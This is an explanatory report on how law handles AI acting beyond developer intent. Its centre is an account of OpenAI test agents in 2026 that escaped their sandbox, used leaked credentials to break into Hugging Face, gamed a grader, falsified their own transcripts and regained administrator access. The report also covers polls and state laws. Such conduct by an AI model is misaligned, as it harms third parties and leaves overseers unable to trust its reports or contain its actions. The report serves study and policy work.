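# Legal responses to AI systems acting beyond their developers' intent

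## What counts as an AI system acting beyond its developers' intent?

An AI system acts beyond its developers' intent when it pursues an aim, or uses a means, that the people who built it did not want. Researchers call this misalignment. It became a practical matter for lawyers in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The law on break-ins, injuries and dangerous products was developed to deal with human decisions, and courts and legislatures now must work out how much of it applies when no human decided on the harmful act.

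An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a user account, with little human direction. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several statutes set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use, for itself or for customers. A hospital that buys a scheduling agent is only a deployer, and if the agent misbehaves, the hospital and the developer can argue over who is responsible. OpenAI filled both roles in July 2026. It had built the models and was running them on its own systems, so no customer was involved in what its agents did.

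### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

In 2025, a user asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, though the user had not wanted it to. This is a small example of a system acting beyond its developer's intent, because OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before doing anything irreversible.

In misuse, by contrast, a person supplies the harmful goal and the system carries it out. Hugging Face at first had reason to think it was facing misuse. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system whose underlying model the company could not identify. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Either possibility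 implied a human attacker. Hugging Face could not determine from its own logs whether a person had ordered the attack, and the answer came only from OpenAI's records.

Ordinary malfunction is a separate case, in which the system attempts what its user asked but does it badly. An example arose during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used AI agents to analyse the evidence, and that one agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which they took some time to notice. They treated the omission as an error and saw no sign of lying, but wrote that they were not confident they would have caught a lie. Even specialists with access to a model's working notes can therefore find it hard to tell a mistake from misalignment.

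Intent is harder to pin down for a trained model than for a conventional program, because developers reward results rather than write out the model's behaviour line by line. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task as its developer designed it, which researchers call reward hacking. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that later led the attack, it found agents that had earned rewards after probing parts of their computing environment unrelated to the task, and such probing grew more common during one training run. The training had encouraged behaviour that nobody wanted. A developer can have good reason to expect an act it did not intend, and much of liability law depends on the difference between what a developer intended and what it had reason to expect.

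### Two definitions of loss of control

Legislators and scientists call the more serious cases of such conduct "loss of control", but they disagree about where it begins. Two definitions carry particular weight because large groups of experts and officials developed them together. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, defines loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by an international group of experts, defines it more narrowly, as one or more systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

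Under the Code's wording, losing any one of the three abilities is enough. The Safety Report's wording depends on whether control can be recovered. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, apply both wordings to an incident from that year in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The incident fits the Code's wording because the people using the agent could not reliably direct it, but it does not fit the Safety Report's because they had no trouble stopping it afterwards.

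Stix and colleagues nonetheless advise against reading the Code so literally. Their stronger reason is that the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be capable of spreading at scale, and losing one database meets neither condition. Their other reason is that the research literature contains no concrete loss-of-control scenario this small. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who write such scenarios mostly write about disasters, and Stix and colleagues kept only the scenarios whose cost they could estimate.

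American drafters have sometimes used broader definitions. In a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, loss of control includes cases where a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would cover the unwanted purchase made by OpenAI's Operator.

### Three degrees

The Playbook's way round the quarrel is to grade events by degree. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Twelve of these had enough detail for a cost estimate. The researchers then placed each of the twelve on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Estimated economic cost stands in for both. The score runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

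score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale corresponds to a loss of $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase in losses adds a little under seven points. A loss of $1 million scores about 41, and a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62. Stix and colleagues use the $1.4 billion figure as a boundary. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that amount for inflation.

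Stix and colleagues call cases below that line Deviation, meaning some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. They do not count Deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some cases may be early signs of something worse. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall above the line as Bounded Loss of Control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult and costly but still possible. The remaining four are cases of Strict Loss of Control, which is permanent and total, with human extinction as the standard example.

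### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

OpenAI's own technical report on the attack and an inquiry by three outside investigators both appeared on 26 August 2026. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI agents, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR took no payment for the inquiry but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed the list of seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had to rely on one of the two models involved in the attack to read them, and their counts are estimates.

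The attack arose from a routine internal test using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a given piece of software. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated computing environment, or sandbox, and disabled some of the safeguards it applies to its products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but not with those safeguards disabled. A statute that imposes duties only when a model is released would therefore not cover most of this activity.

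The agents had permission to hack, but their instructions named one weakness for each exercise and stated that any other route would count as a failure. Many of the exercises may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents later discussed among themselves came from that group. Agents that were stuck began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but both barriers failed. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, more than 70,000 of them in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

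OpenAI says the agents broke in to find solutions to the exercises. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the required answer and expected the grader to check how they got it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. In both accounts the agents wanted a passing grade, and neither account describes a plan to make money or to damage Hugging Face.

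The evidence for whether the agents knew they were out of bounds is their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) prints a passage in which one agent noted that the group was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and called this "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. A fellow agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the activity was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

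The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications they saw were small trials, and where agents gave reasons, the target was always the automatic grader, not a human reader. Anyone who wants to use such transcripts as evidence in court will still have to account for tampering by some of the agents.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from its AI-based monitoring. Its forensic reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, told the public on 16 July, and reported the matter to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.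 No OpenAI alert went off until 19 July, when one flagged suspicious activity on the company's internal systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, linked them to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI closed that gap and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents were on the internet again. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning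 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message exchange or grasp its significance, though it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". These dates bear on the legal questions of what a careful developer would have done and when a deadline for reporting an incident starts to run.

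OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories, a range of production credentials and some internal data. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, again quoted by Schneier on Security, the customer content they accessed was limited to five datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site or with the software it distributes. Neither company has reported any bodily injury, and the known losses are copied data, exposed secrets and a great deal of repair work.

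### Other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents took other actions that summer that the company considers either separate from the attack on Hugging Face or side effects of it, and other developers had similar cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

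| Date (2026) | System | Conduct | Harm | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI research agents in training | Reached the internet without permission; used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | None reported | OpenAI, August |
| 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI agents in a cyber test | Took administrator-level control of an internal service | Outage of that service | OpenAI, August |
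| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack | Took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud provider; used an account at another, unnamed company to store files | Misuse of both as staging points; Modal reports that its own platform stayed secure | OpenAI, August |
| 13 to 19 July | OpenAI agents, some of them running on a second unreleased model | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Rebuilding of the cluster; no effect on customer data | OpenAI, August |
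| From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests | A malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, 30 July |

The table omits many incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues also cite an incident report from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Nearly everything known about these events comes from the companies whose systems misbehaved. The exception is Hugging Face, which could describe the break-in but could not say who was responsible.

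On the Playbook's scale, all of the events in the table are Deviations, and so is the attack on Hugging Face. The next degree requires losses of about $1.4 billion, far more than the damage the two companies describe. The attack fits the category less well on persistence. A Deviation should be easy to contain, but OpenAI needed several attempts. It lost containment again within days of its repairs in early July. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI shut down the last known working copy from the research model's family on 29 July. Stix and colleagues measure severity and persistence by the same cost estimate, so an event that causes little financial loss but is hard to contain scores low on both. Their scale is therefore poorly suited to incidents of this sort.

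Under the Safety Report's definition, nobody lost control, since OpenAI could stop the test runs and did so soon after it understood what was happening. The Code's definition, read literally, does apply, because for days OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It could have shut them down at any time from May onwards if the people with the authority to do so had understood what others in the company had already seen. Courts have long experience with this kind of case, in which a defendant could have prevented a harm but did not look closely enough. They have no experience with a machine that nobody can stop.

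### Three kinds of legal tool

Some laws impose duties before any harm occurs. They may require a developer to assess its models' risks, publish a safety framework (a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), secure its systems and report serious incidents to a public authority. A regulator can enforce these duties without waiting for a victim, so such laws suit events in which data moved but nobody was hurt. But legislators have to define in advance which events count. If their definition requires a death, or a model already on the market, the Hugging Face attack may fall outside it.

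Liability applies after harm occurs, when a claimant sues for compensation for a loss. The claimant must usually show that the defendant was careless, and OpenAI's missed warnings between May and July are the sort of evidence a claimant would look for. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant still needs a loss that the court will recognise. In many legal systems, the cost of replacing stolen credentials is harder to recover than the cost of a broken leg.

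Criminal law is especially hard to apply to the July 2026 break-in because serious offences generally require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The agents' written reasoning comes closest to showing guilty knowledge, but software cannot be put on trial. The people at OpenAI had not wanted the break-in, and by the company's account they did not link it to their agents until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

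## How worried are the public and the experts?

Most Americans thought AI could endanger humanity long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in barely changed poll results. In May 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch, 61 per cent believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Large majorities have since told pollsters that they want rules for AI. It is less clear how much AI matters to them when they vote.

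### American polls after the break-ins

Five national polls measured public opinion on AI in September and October 2026. Quinnipiac University published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and CBS News published its own in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews by the polling firm YouGov. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post.

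| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16 to 18 September; 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
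| AP-NORC | Autumn, before the elections; adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October; adults on an Ipsos panel | How high is the risk that AI leads to human extinction? | High 33% |

The wording of the questions can account for much of the gap between Quinnipiac's total of 73 per cent and the ABC poll's 33 per cent. A person who thinks extinction unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that future systems might threaten it, but would have to call the risk high to count in the ABC figure.

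### What changed and what did not

In autumn 2026, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. The share had been about the same in August 2025, eleven months before the attack on Hugging Face. Government Technology reported that 58 per cent of all adults in that earlier poll feared that AI could "risk the future of humankind".

Other measures were nearly as flat. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. That was the highest reading since the question was first asked in March, but the margin of error was three points either way, so the rise may be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing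 too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63 per cent in February, compared with AP-NORC's 64 per cent in the autumn. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while AP-NORC's results leave almost no one undecided.

Opinion probably stayed stable because the break-ins confirmed what most people already believed. Lack of attention does not seem to be the reason, since 69 per cent of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

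The gap between the parties has widened. In late May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans. In March, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* had found that Republicans were among the voters most concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In the ABC poll in October, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans said the risk of extinction was high. The polls were run by different firms and asked different questions, so we can't use them to measure the size of the change, but their results suggest the same direction. President Trump has opposed a slowdown and called the warnings a hoax, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view.

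### Rogue agents, misuse, jobs and rules

Headlines about "AI fears" tend to combine opinions that call for different laws. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents causing harm. CBS also found that most people worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and that a larger share worry that someone will use it to harm people.

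Some poll questions don't distinguish between AI systems acting beyond their developers' intent and people misusing them. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", the largest share for any danger on its list. That phrase covers both what OpenAI's agents did in July and hacking by a criminal gang using a chatbot.

Fear for jobs is at least as common. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported in June that 53 per cent of respondents worried about their own job or that of someone they live with. In October, 65 per cent of the ABC sample saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that voters asked to choose lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of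 human control. The two worries are also linked. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects, and that fear for jobs was especially high among those who want the government to restrict AI. Some of the support for restrictions may therefore come from people who are mainly worried about jobs.

Support for regulating AI is very broad. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. It also found that 86 per cent favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were opposed. The second result is stronger evidence of support, because those in favour were accepting that development might slow. Most adults already supported regulation before the break-ins. In August 2025, 68 per cent of 4,446 adults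 wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The parties are closer on regulation than on the pace of development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans want AI strictly regulated.

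People agree less about who should make the rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll in which 28 per cent of voters would leave oversight to the industry, 26 per cent to the states, 24 per cent to Congress and 11 per cent to the president. A month later, in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63 per cent lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. About four in ten of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on the subject.

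Opinion is also unsettled on how to weigh safety against competition with China. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent took the opposite view. Yet most people in the CBS poll, taken the same week, thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently hold both opinions until a pollster makes them choose, as legislators must. Polls like these are good evidence that a safety law would meet little public hostility but poor evidence of support for any particular bill, because "guardrails" could mean a duty to report incidents, strict liability or a ban, and a person who wants one of these may dislike the others.

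### Opinion outside the United States

People outside the United States also worry about losing control of AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, an average of 60 per cent across the countries polled thought there was a very or somewhat real threat of an AI-based defence system "breaking free of human control" and endangering humanity. The figure appears in the terms of a Manifold prediction market, *Public opinion, late 2025*. The survey question brings weapons to mind, which probably raises the number, and the survey took place well before the break-ins.

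In its annual international study of attitudes to AI, Ipsos (2026) found that a strong majority of people do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway. Daily use therefore doesn't show that people are content with how companies develop the technology. These results don't measure demand for law, so they cannot show whether people in other countries want stricter rules than Americans do.

### How much the issue weighs at the ballot box

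Salience is how much an issue weighs in what voters and politicians do, as distinct from their opinion of it. One measure of it is an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read this as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to address AI policy.

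The NBC question asked about AI and data centres together, so the result doesn't show how many of those voters had AI itself in mind. Candidates campaigned on data centres, which are large buildings full of computers that may be built near voters' homes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the factor that mattered to over half of voters as "AI data centers", and in its earlier polling, people's doubts came from concerns about the environment and local resources. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed data centres in their communities, but a voter can object to a noisy data centre nearby without having any view on what an AI agent does in a test environment.

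An issue can also easily count as a "major factor," because voters in exit polls can give that answer about many issues at once. Roughly nine in ten gave it about government corruption (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick their single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Concern about AI is thus widespread but seldom decides votes. That may help explain the shortage of legislation, but so may lobbying and party politics.

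### What AI researchers think

The figure newspapers quote most often comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, nineteen months before the attack on Hugging Face. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

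The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. A year earlier, the median had been 5 per cent (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

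These are guesses about something without precedent, and they can change greatly with the wording of the question. The surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

The low response rate is a further weakness. In a comment on the previous round, posted under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. The share putting the probability at 10 per cent or more would then fall from about 40 per cent to nearer 20 per cent. The same assumption would cut the newer 51 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even then, a sizeable minority of researchers would take the danger seriously.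 The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because frontier companies now publish less at these venues and their staff are probably underrepresented. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods.

Estimates are much higher among people selected less carefully. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, its audience gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Palisade Research, a non-profit group, has released video interviews with twelve current and former AI laboratory staff, one of whom puts the chance of extinction at roughly half. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí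 lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Estimates with the same number can also refer to different outcomes and time frames. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI Impacts question had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction.

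Like the public, researchers worry more about misuse than about machines acting alone. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent said AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Most (72 per cent) wanted more safety research, but they disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34 per cent favouring a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

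Two other exercises drew on experts chosen for their knowledge of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in successive rounds. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for each of 18 of the 24 types of risk, if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The experts expected practical countermeasures to make harm less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for several risks, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, took no vote but described wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. It appeared in February, before the summer's break-ins.

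### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The early version had 1,171 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

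The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. This would give governments and companies the option of slowing down later, but the letter did not demand a slowdown. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Amodei did not call for a slowdown himself until September.

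People chose whether to sign the letter, so it cannot show what share of AI employees agree with it. Their employers were not neutral either. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Still, the signatures show that senior people at competing firms publicly accepted that no company can safely slow down alone, and asked for government help.

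### The dissenters

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more likely than staff at AI companies to doubt that it would lead to explosive growth. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported on a small survey of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted after the break-ins. In that survey, 52.4 per cent thought that human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

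Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known dissenter. He argues that human-level intelligence requires a grasp of the physical world and an ability to plan, which language models lack. He also argues that greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine want to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in for the sake of a test score, without needing any such desire. LeCun wants governments to regulate products but not research, a rule that would have exempted the internal test that led to the attack.

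Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also considers language models too unreliable to amount to general intelligence, but he still supports regulation because he thinks an unreliable system in wide use is dangerous even if it isn't superhuman. In May 2023 he urged a US Senate committee to put AI under independent oversight.

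## What do American state laws require, and did they cover the 2026 break-ins?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Only California's was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's law requires developers to report four kinds of serious incident to the state. The break-in did not fit three of them, because nobody was hurt and the losses were too small, and it is debatable whether it fit the fourth.

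Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill also by state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom described the new law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois later copied much of its text, including the definition of a reportable incident.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

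SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the copy of the act in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Stricter duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to California and EU rules.

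The act's definition of a frontier model depends on computing power, not release, so the act can cover a model like the unreleased one that ran most of the agents in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, treats both models involved as frontier models.

A frontier developer with less revenue has fewer duties. It must publish a basic report on each model it releases, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under the act itself.

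### What a large developer must do

The main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and uses outside assessors. It must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responds to incidents, and handles risks from using its models internally. The act specifically mentions the risk that a model will get round oversight inside the company.

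SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. Each developer writes its own framework, which the state can then enforce. Kodama and Chen stress that the commitments in a framework are legally binding, with a possible fine for each breach. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all already weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at certain danger points.

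A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The duty arises when the developer makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for testing. OpenAI never intended to release its research model, so it had no reason to publish a report on it.

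For models that stay inside the company, the act relies on confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a law ties reporting to assessments but sets no minimum for them, companies have an incentive to assess less. SB 53 limits this problem a little by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and then to do what it has described.

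Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. When an incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The official reporting form requires only the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

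The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These rules don't cover contractors. Other employees in California have only the state's general whistleblower law, which, as Kodama and Chen explain, protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of a statute.

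Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer. For the biggest companies, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act closely follows California's. Among other changes, it defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

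Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. A later section discusses that opposition as part of the argument over preemption.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
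|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
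| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

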